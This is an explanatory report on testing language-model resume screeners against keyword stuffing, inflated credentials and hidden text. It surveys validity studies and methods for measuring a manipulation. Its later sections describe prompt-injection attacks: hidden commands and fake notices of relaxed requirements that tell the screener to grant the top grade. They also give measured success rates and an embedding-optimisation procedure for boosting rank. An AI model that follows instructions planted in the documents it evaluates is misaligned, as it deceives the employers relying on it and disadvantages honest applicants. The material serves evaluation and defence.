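# Keyword stuffing and exaggerated credentials: how robust are language-model application screeners?

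## How a language model turns an application into a score

Employers that receive more job applications than their recruiters can read have long used software to sort them. In newer systems, called screeners, a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language) compares each application with the job description and returns a decision, a score or a ranking. Applicants write most of the text that a screener judges, so they have some influence over the result. Careers advisers recommend describing true experience in the employer's own vocabulary. Applicants can also use less honest methods, such as repeating the job description's terms without having the skills, overstating a job title, inventing a degree, or adding text to the file that only software will detect.

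Nobody has a good count of the employers that use screeners. The best available figure comes from SHRM, a US-based association of human-resources professionals, which surveyed its own research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of those who answered, 39% worked in organizations that had adopted AI in human resources, and 27% reported its use in recruiting. These numbers are weak because SHRM did not weight the answers to match employers at large and gives the sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another. SHRM has no separate percentage for resume screening, but it lists screening and matching resumes among the most common recruiting uses, along with writing job postings and scheduling interviews, so the share with a screener is probably below 27%. Surveys from companies that serve the hiring market report higher figures. Hirevue's *2026 Global AI in Hiring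 Report* (2026) gives a figure of 43% for resume screening in a survey of over 3,100 hiring managers, and Bramwell (2026), in *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, reports a Resume Genius poll in which 79% of 1,000 US hiring managers said their companies used AI somewhere in hiring.

Nearly all the evidence on manipulated applications is about jobs. The closest documented case outside hiring is scientific peer review, where some authors tried in 2025 to sway reviews with injected text.

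### From the file to the shortlist

Suppose someone who has worked for two years as an assistant in a hospital's purchasing office applies for a job as a data analyst. The employer wants three years' experience, knowledge of SQL (a language for querying databases) and practice building dashboards. The applicant uploads a resume as a PDF.

The screener first needs plain text. *Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese technology company Alibaba extracts it in its hiring platform. The software converts every file to PDF and collects the stored text, along with its position on the page. It then turns each page into an image and runs character recognition on areas with no stored text. About 20% of the resumes examined had columns or sidebars that break the usual reading order, so software reading straight across the page would mix a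 list of skills into a job history. To prevent this, a layout model marks out the blocks of text, and the program sorts them and numbers the lines. An elaborate template can still hurt an honest applicant at this stage. The stored text may also include words that a person looking at the page does not see, which a dishonest applicant can use to gain an advantage.

The next step is to parse the text into fields. Alibaba's system sends the numbered text to a small language model three times in parallel, once each for personal details, jobs and education. For long passages, the model returns only line numbers and the software copies the original lines, so the model can't paraphrase them. The software also discards any job whose employer and title do not occur in the source document. This check removes jobs the model made up, but not those the applicant made up, because they appear in the document.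 Some parsers also make inferences. Microsoft, for example, tells applicants that its careers site infers skills from their work history and education, and encourages them to edit the result.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* that current systems typically start by sorting a resume into fields, and often filter it by matching keywords or rules against the job requirements. A filter that looks for "SQL" will reject the purchasing assistant who wrote "database queries" and keep an applicant who listed SQL but has never used a database.

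The alternative to matching words is to compare embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a piece of text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of likeness is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. For a job description with embedding *J* and a resume with embedding *R*:

similarity = (*J* · *R*) / (|*J*| |*R*|)

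The top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom line removes the effect of their lengths. Using lists of two numbers instead of thousands, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, used this measure to pair 1,000 LinkedIn profiles with plausible vacancies for their experiments, and kept only pairs that scored at least 0.5. "Database queries" and "SQL" should score as similar, so an embedding filter is less likely than a keyword filter to penalise people who use the wrong synonym. But the score measures only how similar two texts are, and false text can closely resemble a job description.

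Embeddings can also supply the rating itself, as in a product from the payroll company ADP. The product compares an applicant's experience, past roles and skills separately with the job description, then combines the three weighted sub-scores into one of four ratings, from "excellent match" to "low match" (ADP, *Profile Relevance FAQ’s*, 2026).

More often, "AI screener" means a language model that receives the resume and gives an opinion. The model gets one block of text containing the employer's instructions, the job description and the resume. Employ's *Talent Fit AI Brief* describes a simple version, which the company offers in the recruiting platforms JazzHR, Lever and Jobvite. The software strips identifying details from the resume and instructs a commercial model to act as a recruiter. The model returns a yes or no, with strengths and points to clarify. It bases its answer only on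 the resume and the job description and follows no formula, so any influence a phrase has on the model directly affects the answer.

According to the *AI Transparency Statement* from PageUp, another vendor, its model first lists the skills a job needs, with weights that the recruiter can change. The model then matches skills in the resume to that list where it finds specific evidence, and ordinary code computes the score. An applicant's text therefore can't change how the score is calculated, but it can affect what the model accepts as evidence. A detailed, invented account of using SQL could count as evidence just as a true one would.

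Vendors stress that a person makes the final decision. Greenhouse rejects nobody automatically and sends resumes that its software cannot analyse to manual review. ADP applies no cut-off and keeps every application visible. The rating still determines which applications get read first. Workday's *Concept* (2023), a help page for its HiredScore product, advises recruiters with many candidates to list the A grades at the top and work from there. Someone at the bottom of a list of 400 may never have their application read, even though no one rejected it. A recruiter who opens a resume sees only the visible page, but can still be influenced by hidden text if the model's written summary repeats a skill that appears nowhere else.

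### What form the judgment takes

A language model can deliver its opinion in several forms, and the form determines how much a change of wording can achieve. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tried six of them on four models:

- a pass or fail
- a grade from 1 to 5
- a score from 0 to 100
- a rating of each requirement as present, absent or unclear
- a choice between two resumes
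- a ranking of four

The researchers wrote 210 artificial resumes for 14 jobs, some with required qualifications removed and others with preferred ones added, and gave each resume to every model 20 times.

These edits changed the 0-to-100 score most. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3 gave the basic resume an average of 72.0. Removing three required qualifications lowered the average to 59.5, and adding three preferred ones raised it to 81.2. When asked for a pass-or-fail decision instead, the same model shortlisted every version every time. The model had only the text to go on, so an applicant who falsely claimed the three extra qualifications in the same words would have gained the same nine points.

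Rating each requirement separately should make a screener harder to fool, since each rating needs its own evidence. Roy and colleagues found that, in ratings of this kind, all four models reliably detected added qualifications, but detection of missing ones ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An employer who relies on such ratings to catch missing qualifications should first test the model it plans to use.

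Different models score on different scales. The cut-off that best reproduced each model's own pass-or-fail decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for two of the others, so a score of 65 means a likely pass from MiniMax-M3 and a likely fail from those two. When models compare resumes, the order also affects the result. Every model picked the stronger of two resumes more often when it came second, and two of the four picked it less than half the time when it came first. With four resumes, the strongest did best in last place. Applicants cannot usually control their position, but researchers who measure how many places a manipulated resume climbs need to vary the order, because otherwise the climb may come from the resume's position rather than its text.

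Commercial products mostly return grades; Workday uses four and PageUp uses five. For their experiments, Mu and colleagues used three (no match, potential match and strong match), numbered 0, 1 and 2, and counted a manipulation as successful if it raised the number. The attack success rate is the share of manipulated applications that score higher than their unmanipulated versions. It can miss real effects when there are so few grades, because a resume may improve a good deal without reaching the next grade, and one already in the top grade cannot score higher.

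### Ways of changing the text

An applicant can edit a resume by changing the wording without claiming anything new, by making false claims, or by adding a command to the software. Some terms for particular practices do not fit neatly into one of these categories.

| Term | What the applicant does | The purchasing assistant's version |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring | Rewords true experience to fit the job description | "Ran weekly database queries" becomes "wrote SQL queries for weekly reports" |
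| Keyword stuffing | Adds or repeats terms from the job description without evidence of the skills they name | A skills line of "SQL, SQL reporting, dashboards, dashboard reporting", with nothing in the job history behind it |
| Credential exaggeration | Overstates something real, such as years, title, level of skill or size of an achievement | Two years in the office become four |
| Fabrication | Claims a job, degree, certificate or skill that does not exist | A data-analysis certificate from a course the applicant never took |
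| Data injection | Hides a list of skills, experience or credentials in the file, with no command | Not visible on the page |
| Instruction injection | Tells the screener what to conclude | Usually not visible on the page |

Tailoring changes only the wording of an application, while exaggeration and fabrication make false claims. Keyword stuffing can do either. Repeating "SQL" five times adds no claim if the job history already documents it, but listing "dashboards" with no experience of them implies a skill the applicant lacks. Data injection differs from all of these because the added words are hidden. They may be true, false or copied from the job description. Zhang and colleagues found hidden injections in about 1% of nearly 200,000 real resumes. They suspect that applicants prefer lists to commands because a hidden skill can pass through parsing into the skills field and count there,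 whereas a crude command may drop out before any model acts on it.

People disagree about where honest tailoring ends. *The new arms race*, an article by the US job site College Recruiter, treats rewording and reordering real experience as acceptable, inventing titles, dates and certificates as unacceptable, and keyword stuffing, hidden keywords and hidden prompts as a grey area. Some applicants argue that hidden keywords are not lies because the words relate to the job. Employers reply that the practice is deceptive, like filling a web page with invisible terms to raise its search ranking. The employers' argument is stronger, because an applicant who really has a skill can list it where the recruiter will see it.

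Visible wording is harder to judge. When employers filter on exact terms, honest applicants have good reason to copy them, and College Recruiter advises them to do so truthfully. But a term rarely specifies a level of skill. If the purchasing assistant changed a few lines in a colleague's queries, "wrote SQL queries" is generous, and two fair-minded recruiters could disagree about whether it is false. A job title raises the same problem when an "assistant" spent most of the week on analysis. A sensible test is whether the applicant could defend the line in an interview, but a screener that receives only the resume cannot apply this test.

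### What the applicant knows and controls

In their research on manipulation, Zhang and colleagues assume that the applicant has full control over the file, including its layout and any hidden text, and knows in general that employers use automated screening. The applicant does not know the system's design, its instructions to the model or its parsing rules, and cannot try it out. The job description is public, so the applicant can still tailor the application to it or stuff the file with its keywords. The employer controls the requirements, their weights and the form of the judgment.

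The assumption fits most applicants, but a determined one can find out more than it suggests, because vendors publish a fair amount about their systems. Greenhouse names OpenAI as the supplier behind its resume matching, and PageUp says it uses Anthropic's models through Amazon. ADP names two of its embedding models, one of which OpenAI sells to anyone. An applicant could use that model to score several drafts against a job description and send the best, even without knowing the weights ADP gives its three sub-scores. This knowledge may go out of date. Employ tells customers that it has switched language models only if it thinks the change is relevant to them, so a resume tuned to last month's model may be scored by a different one.

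## Testing whether a score follows qualifications

A researcher can easily see that a resume's score rose after an edit. To call the rise a mistake, the researcher also has to know how qualified the applicant really is, and reliable records of that hardly exist.

### Why past decisions make a poor answer key

The obvious approach is to compare a screener with human recruiters. *Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching* (Vaishampayan, Leary and colleagues) did this for GPT-4, using 736 resumes submitted to real job openings. *Signal or Noise?* (Varshney and Ganuthula, 2025) compared three models with three recruitment experts and found that the models' scores differed significantly from the experts'. Such a difference doesn't show who is wrong. Recruiters may also disagree with each other about the same resume. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) imitates this by using several language models as judges, and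 they also reached only limited agreement.

An employer's past hires are no better as a standard, because the employer learns how well people work only if it hires them. If it rejected the purchasing assistant three years ago, no record shows how good a data analyst that person would have become. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Testing a screener against old shortlists also rewards it for reproducing their errors. If keyword-heavy resumes impressed past recruiters, a model that favors the same resumes will look accurate.

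Vendors have published little evidence on whether their scores follow qualifications. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 18 vendors of pre-employment assessments that found published validation studies from only one. The paper's own method doesn't need hiring records.

### Building pairs with a known answer

Castleman and colleagues change the qualifications on one resume, so they know which version is better without asking anyone. They define "better" with two axioms. Let *Q*(*A*) be the set of job-relevant qualifications that applicant *A* has.

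- **Strict preference:** if *Q*(*A*) contains everything in *Q*(*B*) and at least one thing more, a valid screener ranks *A* above *B*.
- **Indifference:** if *Q*(*A*) = *Q*(*B*), a valid screener treats the two as equally qualified, whatever else differs between them.

Suppose the data-analyst job calls for SQL and dashboards. An applicant with both should outrank one with only SQL. The axioms do not determine who should rank higher when one applicant has only SQL and the other only dashboards, because neither set of skills contains the other. Leaving such pairs out means the researchers do not have to decide how much each skill is worth, but it also means the test does not cover a choice recruiters face all the time.

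The researchers collected 186 job descriptions from Greenhouse job boards, mostly from technology companies. A language model split each description into required and preferred qualifications, then wrote a base resume that met every requirement and none of the preferences. It made worse versions by removing one, two or three required qualifications at random, and better versions by adding one, two or three preferred ones. To make equal pairs, the researchers had a model reword a copy of the base resume without changing the qualifications. They then gave the two resumes different names, or different awards and memberships, to suggest applicants of different race or gender. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a set of resumes, in case a model favoured its own writing. This produced 2,361 unequal pairs and 4,448 equal ones.

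The researchers read 80 pairs by hand and threw out four with minor errors, such as a skill that changed only in the summary at the top. They also dropped unequal pairs that differed by fewer than 120 characters. Removing these pairs changed no model's result by more than 0.03.

Each screener then received a job description and two resumes in random order. It could pick either one or decline to choose. Two measures summarise its answers:

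criterion validity = (unequal pairs in which it picks the better resume) / (all unequal pairs)

discriminant validity = (equal pairs in which it declines to choose) / (all equal pairs)

Criterion validity and discriminant validity both run from 0 to 1, and neither means much alone. A screener that always declines to choose between applicants scores 1 for discriminant validity but 0 for criterion validity. One that always chooses at random scores 0 for discriminant validity and about 0.5 for criterion validity.

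### How nine models did

The nine models in the experiment date from 2024 and 2025. Where the table gives a range for criterion validity, each end is the result on resumes by one of the two writers.

| Model | Criterion validity, one qualification apart | Criterion validity, three apart | Share of errors that picked the worse resume | Discriminant validity, software engineering jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
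| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.99 | 7% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 0.83–0.90 | 0.98–0.99 | 10% | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82–0.88 | 0.98 | 6% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.74–0.82 | 0.96–0.99 | 12% | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.73–0.84 | 0.95–0.99 | 16% | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.66–0.73 | 0.91–0.95 | 6% | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64–0.67 | 0.73–0.81 | 65% | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.50–0.59 | 0.86–0.97 | 7% | 0.72 |
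| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44–0.50 | 0.76–0.88 | 6% | 0.96 |

Most models nearly always picked the better resume when the two differed by three qualifications, but even Claude Sonnet 4 failed on about a tenth of the pairs that differed by one. Castleman and colleagues suspect that such close pairs are common in hiring for competitive jobs. Larger and newer models generally did better, so current models may well do better than these did.

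In most of the errors, the model declined to choose between the two resumes. An employer can send those pairs to a recruiter, but many screening systems have to produce a ranking and can't let the model decline. Llama 3.3 70B seldom picks the worse resume because it so often picks neither, while Llama 3.1 8B nearly always picks one, and in most of its errors it picks the worse one.

Gemma 3 12B almost always picks the better applicant when one is much stronger, so an employer who tested only for that would be satisfied. Yet given two equally qualified software engineers, it chose one over the other in 63% of pairs. The researchers found that some of the reasons models gave for choosing between equals were untrue, such as crediting one resume with better formatting when the two were formatted much alike. A screener that prefers one of two equal resumes for no good reason is responding to something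 other than qualifications, which an applicant might discover by chance and exploit.

These figures depend on the instructions as well as the model. After a person reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, Gemma 3 12B's criterion validity for software engineering fell from 0.96 to 0.69, while its discriminant validity rose from 0.37 to 0.89, because it declined much more often. Claude Sonnet 4's criterion validity barely changed. Criterion validity was also 0.09 lower on average with real resumes from a Reddit forum, which the researchers edited in the same way, so the main results probably overstate validity in real hiring.

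The answer key is also questionable in places. In one pair that Castleman and colleagues give as an example of a common error, one applicant has a computer science degree and the other lists no education. Seven of eight models declined to choose, which counted as a mistake. But the models may have been right, because the job asked for a degree "or equivalent practical experience", and an applicant with enough experience would meet that requirement without a degree.

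Keyword stuffing fits easily into this scheme. Repeating "SQL" adds nothing to *Q*(*A*), so a plain resume and its stuffed version form an equal pair, and a screener that prefers the stuffed one fails on discriminant validity. False claims are harder to place because the axioms concern the qualifications a person has, while a screener can use only those listed on the resume. In the experiment the two always match, because the applicants are fictional and no resume contains a lie. A screener could therefore score perfectly on both measures and still rank a convincing liar first. High criterion validity makes this more likely, because it requires a model to respond to each added qualification.

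### Scores, pass-or-fail decisions and order

Roy and colleagues used the same method to build the resumes for their comparison of six forms of judgment. The 14 jobs came from the Indian labour market and covered information technology, legal services, healthcare operations, medicine and education. For each job, the researchers chose three required and three preferred qualifications. They then made every version of a base resume that lacked one or more of the required qualifications, and every version that added one or more of the preferred ones. Each job therefore had 15 resumes, made up of the base resume, seven worse versions and seven better ones. The study included 16,800 evaluations across all jobs, models and repeated runs.

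The researchers also asked 15 specialists to compare base resumes with edited ones. Of 186 judgments, 79.6% agreed with the intended order. This is less reassuring because the base resume always appeared on the left and the edits were highlighted. Even though the specialists could see exactly what had changed, they disagreed with the intended order about a fifth of the time. Some may have been careless, and some of the "required" qualifications may matter less in practice than in a job description. A screener that always matched the intended order would therefore agree with it more often than these specialists did, but that may not be the same as good judgment.

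The next table counts the jobs in which a model's average judgment fell after the loss of a single required qualification.

| Model | Pass or fail | Grade from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 of 14 | 13 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 of 14 | 6 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 14 of 14 |

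Adding one preferred qualification raised the average score in 8 to 13 jobs, depending on the model, but raised the pass rate in no more than four. A study of manipulation that records only passes and fails can therefore miss a real effect.

The comparison somewhat favors scores because it counts any fall in the average, however small. Even if a missing qualification had no effect, random variation could lower the average score in about half the jobs. The pass rate doesn't vary this way for a resume that passes every time, before and after the edit. Nemotron-3-Ultra's result for added qualifications, 8 of 14 jobs, is close to what chance might produce. Most of the other score results are too high to be explained by chance, and after three removals every model's score fell in at least 13 of the 14 jobs.

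The size of the effect depends heavily on which qualification changes. In the software engineering job, Roy and colleagues estimated that losing SQL lowered the score by about 20 points with GPT-OSS-120B and 4 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Losing automated testing, another requirement, raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by 2 points. The three required qualifications had significantly different effects on the score in 39 of the 56 combinations of job and model. By the same reasoning, a false claim could raise an applicant's score a lot or not at all, depending on the skill and the model, so testing a single invented skill will not tell a researcher much about the others.

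To measure the effect of order, Roy and colleagues showed each pair both ways round and each group of four in all 24 orders. Nemotron-3-Ultra picked the stronger resume 58% more often when it came second, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45% more often. Castleman and colleagues randomized the order within each pair. This stops position from consistently favouring the better resume, but any single choice could still be due to position. Showing both orders requires twice as many comparisons, but lets the researcher accept a choice only when the model makes it both times.

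### Measuring a manipulation

A test of manipulation compares an applicant's original resume with an altered copy. The simplest summary is the attack success rate, the share of altered applications rated above their originals. It works for any kind of manipulation, including the planted commands that Roy and colleagues tested in a separate experiment. It can miss effects when grades are coarse, and on a scale of 0 to 100 it counts a rise of one point the same as a rise of 20. Researchers should report the average change in score alongside the success rate.

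Rank gain is the applicant's place before the manipulation minus the place after it, with everyone else's application unchanged. Someone who moves from 120th to 45th has a rank gain of 75. This measure comes closest to what matters in practice, because a recruiter who reads only the top 50 will now see the application. But rank gain also depends on the other applicants. Eight extra points might move someone up five places in one pool and a hundred in another, so rank gains from different studies are hard to compare.

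A false rejection occurs when a defence causes an employer to turn down someone who is qualified and honest. A tester can count false rejections by running honest applications from qualified people through the screener with the defence off and then on, and counting those that pass only when it is off. Even a small error rate can matter when few people cheat. Suppose 10 of 1,000 applicants hide text in their files, close to the 1% that Zhang and colleagues found, and a detector wrongly rejects 2% of the other 990. It would turn away about 20 honest people to catch at most 10 who hid something. The false rejections are the qualified people among those 20.

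### Repeated runs and harmless text

A language model can give the same resume a different score each time. Temperature controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words, but some variation may remain even when developers set it to zero, so Roy and colleagues repeated their calls even at that setting.

Their test of names shows how a single comparison can mislead. Overall, they found no significant difference in scores between resumes with surnames from India's Scheduled Castes and Tribes and resumes with other surnames. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a surgeon's resume 30 points under one surname and 70 under another. If the edit had been a list of keywords instead of a surname, someone who looked only at that pair might have reported that keyword stuffing raised the score by 40 points.

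Averaging repeated scores makes it less likely that the weaker of two resumes will rank higher by chance. Suppose a model's scores for an unchanged resume vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. The difference between two single scores then has a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or about 7. If the scores are normally distributed, a resume that deserves 3 points more than another will score lower in about a third of single comparisons. Averaging 20 runs of each resume reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 5 × √(2/20), or about 1.6, and the wrong order then appears only about 3% of the time.

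Repeated evaluations do not make up for a small sample of people and jobs. The 16,800 evaluations by Roy and colleagues all derive from 14 base resumes, so they measure how four models treat those resumes much more precisely than how the models would treat other resumes.

Repeated runs also cannot show why a score rose. Adding a list of keywords makes a resume longer and pushes the rest of the text down the page, and either change might affect the score whatever the words are. The test therefore needs a control copy with harmless text of about the same length in the same place, such as a sentence about hiking. If the keywords are hidden, the harmless text should be hidden too. The effect of the keywords is the stuffed version's score minus the control's.

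The control also gives the attack success rate a baseline. If the scoring scale is fine enough that ties are rare, an unchanged resume scored twice has a nearly even chance of scoring higher the second time. An attack success rate of 50% may therefore reflect only random variation in the scores. If keyword stuffing raises the scores of 70 applicants in 100 and a harmless sentence raises the scores of 45, the evidence against the screener is the difference of 25 applicants.

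Castleman and colleagues take a similar idea from software testing, where an "equivalent mutant" is a program whose code has changed but whose behaviour has not. Their equal pairs apply this idea to resumes, with changes to names, awards and wording but no planted sentence. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) treats a screener's accuracy and its stability under rewording as separate properties, so wording needs its own control.

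### One applicant, four versions

The following scores are invented. The purchasing assistant prepares three versions of an application for the data-analyst job. A fourth version describes the same person after another year of relevant work. Each score is the average of 20 runs.

| Version | What it contains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | An accurate account of two years' work | 62 |
| Stuffed | The same account, with the job description's terms repeated in a skills list | 70 |
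| Exaggerated | The same account, with two years stretched to four and "assistant" changed to "analyst" | 78 |
| Truly better | An accurate account of three years' work, the last spent writing SQL and building dashboards | 75 |

A copy of the plain version with a harmless sentence scores 63, so adding text makes little difference by itself.

The truly better version scores 13 points higher than the plain one, so the screener does respond to real qualifications. The stuffed version gains 8 points, or 7 after subtracting the effect of the harmless sentence. On this screener, repeating a few terms therefore raises the score by more than half as much as a year of relevant work does.

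On average, the screener correctly scores the stuffed version below the truly better one, by 5 points. But if single scores vary as much as in the calculation above, the stuffed version would score higher in about one comparison in four, and most employers will score each application only once.

Exaggeration does more damage, because the exaggerated version scores 3 points higher than the truly better one. The screener has made no obvious error based on the text alone, since four years as an analyst should score higher than three years in a mixed role. The result would therefore pass a test whose answer key is based on the text, but fail one based on the facts. If the false account is consistent, more careful reading may not help, so someone has to check the dates and the job title.

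The exaggerated version also scores 8 points higher than the stuffed one, so an employer that only removes repeated keywords would miss the form of cheating that raises scores more.

The cut-off determines which versions are shortlisted. At 65, only the plain version fails. At 72, the stuffed version fails too, and at 76 only the exaggerated one passes. An employer with too many applicants might well raise the cut-off to find the best of them, and in this example that would favour the person who lied.

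Attack success rates would hide much of this. Both manipulations raise the score, so each counts as a success, even though exaggeration raises it twice as much. If the screener reported only a grade, and one grade covered scores from 60 to 79, neither manipulation would count. Rank gain would distinguish the two if enough other applicants scored in between. If 30 others scored between 62 and 70 and another 40 between 70 and 78, the stuffed version would climb 30 places and the exaggerated version 70.

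Suppose the employer sets the cut-off at 70 and adds a defence that takes 10 points off any resume with many terms from the job description. The stuffed version drops to 60 and fails, as intended. But the truly better version also uses those terms, because they describe the work, so it drops to 65 and is falsely rejected. The exaggerated version, which adds years and a title but few keywords, keeps its 78 and passes.

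### What the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 does not require tests like these. It bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the city department that enforces the law, the audit must at least compare selection or scoring rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The guide lists no test of whether scores follow qualifications or withstand manipulation, and the law does not oblige employers to act on an audit's results. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring high-risk systems to be robust. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts CVs for recruitment as high-risk. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the requirement will apply to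 recruitment systems from 2 December 2027, but systems already on the market by then will generally be covered only if their design later changes significantly. The technical standards for complying are mostly unfinished. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, lists only one as published, on quality management, so providers cannot yet be sure which robustness tests will be enough.

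## Keyword stuffing: what added job terms do to a score

The effect of keyword stuffing depends on how the software compares a resume with the job description. It may count matching terms, compare embeddings or use a language model to assess the match, and one product may do all three at different stages. Extra job terms have a predictable effect on a count, but their effect on a language model's assessment is less certain and varies widely between models.

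### Counting terms

The simplest matcher lists the terms in the job description and works out what share of them the resume contains. Jagadeesh, Shankar and colleagues, in *AI-Driven Resume Analysis and Enhancement Using Semantic Modeling*, use this formula in a tool that helps applicants improve their resumes:

keyword score = (job terms found in the resume) / (all job terms)

The software counts each term once, however often it occurs, and accepts near matches such as a different spelling. It then adds the keyword score to the cosine similarity of two embeddings, giving each half the weight by default.

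Suppose the data-analyst job names three terms (SQL, dashboards and reporting) and the purchasing assistant's resume contains only SQL. The keyword score is 1/3. If the assistant adds the other two terms to a skills line, the keyword score becomes 1, and the combined score rises by 0.33 even if the embeddings stay the same. The formula doesn't require any evidence of the skills. Writing "SQL" five more times would not change the keyword score.

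Other matchers count how often each term occurs in the job description and the resume. They compare the two lists of counts, *J* and *R*, with the same cosine formula that embedding filters use. If the job description uses each of the three terms once, *J* is (1, 1, 1). If a resume mentions SQL twice and neither of the other terms, *R* is (2, 0, 0). The products of matching entries add up to 2, and the lengths of the lists are √3 and 2, so the similarity is 2 / (√3 × 2), or about 0.58. The table gives the result for this resume and four others.

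| Resume | SQL | Dashboards | Reporting | A word not in the job description | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One job term | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| All three job terms | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.94 |
| All three, with SQL repeated | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| All three, with an unrelated word | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.60 |
| The same, with every job term doubled | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.80 |

Cosine similarity depends on the proportions of the terms, not on how many there are. Adding the two missing terms raises the score from 0.58 to 0.94. Then repeating SQL 12 times lowers it to 0.67, because the resume is now almost entirely about SQL while the job description is not.

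Repetition can also raise the score. The last two rows include an unrelated word, since real resumes contain many words that the job description lacks. Doubling all the job terms raises the score from 0.60 to 0.80, because the unrelated word then makes up a smaller share of the text. Further doubling would bring the score closer to 0.94 but never above it. Pasting in the whole list of job terms several times may therefore raise an applicant's score, even though repeating one favourite term may lower it.

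Many systems adjust the counts with TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which gives more weight to terms that occur in fewer documents. A match on "SQL" then counts for more than a match on "team", which appears in nearly every resume.

### Embeddings and the Arlington study

Samadi, Banerjee and Nilizadeh (2021), in *Attacks against Ranking Algorithms with Text Embeddings*, measured how far added terms can move a resume up a ranking. They collected 100 real computer science resumes from public web pages and randomly picked 50 computer science job adverts from Indeed. They ranked the resumes by cosine similarity to each advert, using TF-IDF in one experiment and embeddings from the Universal Sentence Encoder, a 2018 model, in another.

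The researchers assume the applicant knows which method the employer uses and can run it at home. A program deletes each word from the job advert in turn and measures how much the advert's embedding changes. It takes the 50 words whose deletion changes the embedding most, tries each one separately in the applicant's resume, and ranks them by how much they raise the resume's similarity to the advert. It then adds between one and 50 of the top-ranked words to the resume. The researchers repeated the procedure with phrases of two and three words.

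The average rank gain was 16 places out of 100 with embeddings and about 25 with TF-IDF. With embeddings, phrases worked better than single words, probably because the encoder takes word order into account. Ten single words gained 12 places, ten two-word phrases 21, and ten three-word phrases 25. Twenty two-word phrases gained 30 places, but 50 gained only about 28. With TF-IDF, which ignores word order, single words worked best.

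In another experiment, the applicant did not know how the screener worked but could submit test resumes and see the results. The acceptance rate rose from 20% to about 100% for one screener, which is unsurprising because it used simple rules, such as whether a resume mentioned Python.

The study does not separate stuffing from honest tailoring. Samadi and colleagues write that applicants can't claim skills they lack, but their program added the best-scoring words to every resume without checking whether they were true of the applicant. A press release, the University of Texas at Arlington's *Keywords can hack the hiring process* (2022), presented the result as a way to tailor a resume. An honest applicant could gain only some of the 16 places, and the experiment can't show how many. All the resumes came from one field, so their scores may have been close together, making the gains larger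 than they would be in a more varied pool. Newer embedding models may also respond differently.

### Hidden keywords and language models

A language model can in principle detect that a list of skills has no job history behind it. Mu and colleagues tested how often hidden keywords and three other kinds of hidden text mislead models. They gave nine models a random sample of 150 of their matched LinkedIn profiles and vacancies. Three models ran at two levels of reasoning (text a model writes to work through a problem before answering), which makes 12 settings. Every model had to reply with one of the three grades and nothing else.

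The researchers added four kinds of text:

- **Keywords:** skills from the job description, repeated several times.
- **Invented experience:** a senior job built around the same skills, with a claim that the applicant meets every requirement.
- **Command:** a statement, labelled as an instruction, that the applicant is a strong match.
- **False requirements:** notices that the employer has relaxed the job's requirements, along with orders to give everyone the top grade.

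In this report's terms, hidden keywords and most of the invented experience are data injection, and the other two kinds of text are instruction injection. The researchers put each kind in four places: the start and end of the profile's "About" section, fields such as the name and current position, and the end of the resume. The table gives each kind's attack success rate, averaged over the four places.

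| Model and setting | Keywords | Invented experience | Command | False requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 14.3% | 32.8% | 23.3% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, without reasoning | 22.5% | 46.2% | 32.5% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.2% | 26.8% | 17.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 18.5% | 38.0% | 29.9% | 52.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning | 8.5% | 21.3% | 16.2% | 74.1% |
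| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning | 7.3% | 28.7% | 11.9% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.5% | 28.9% | 39.0% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.3% | 19.2% | 8.1% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.6% | 40.0% | 12.6% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 9.1% | 16.6% | 20.6% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 93.7% | 97.1% | 92.3% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.4% | 99.6% | 82.6% | 99.5% |

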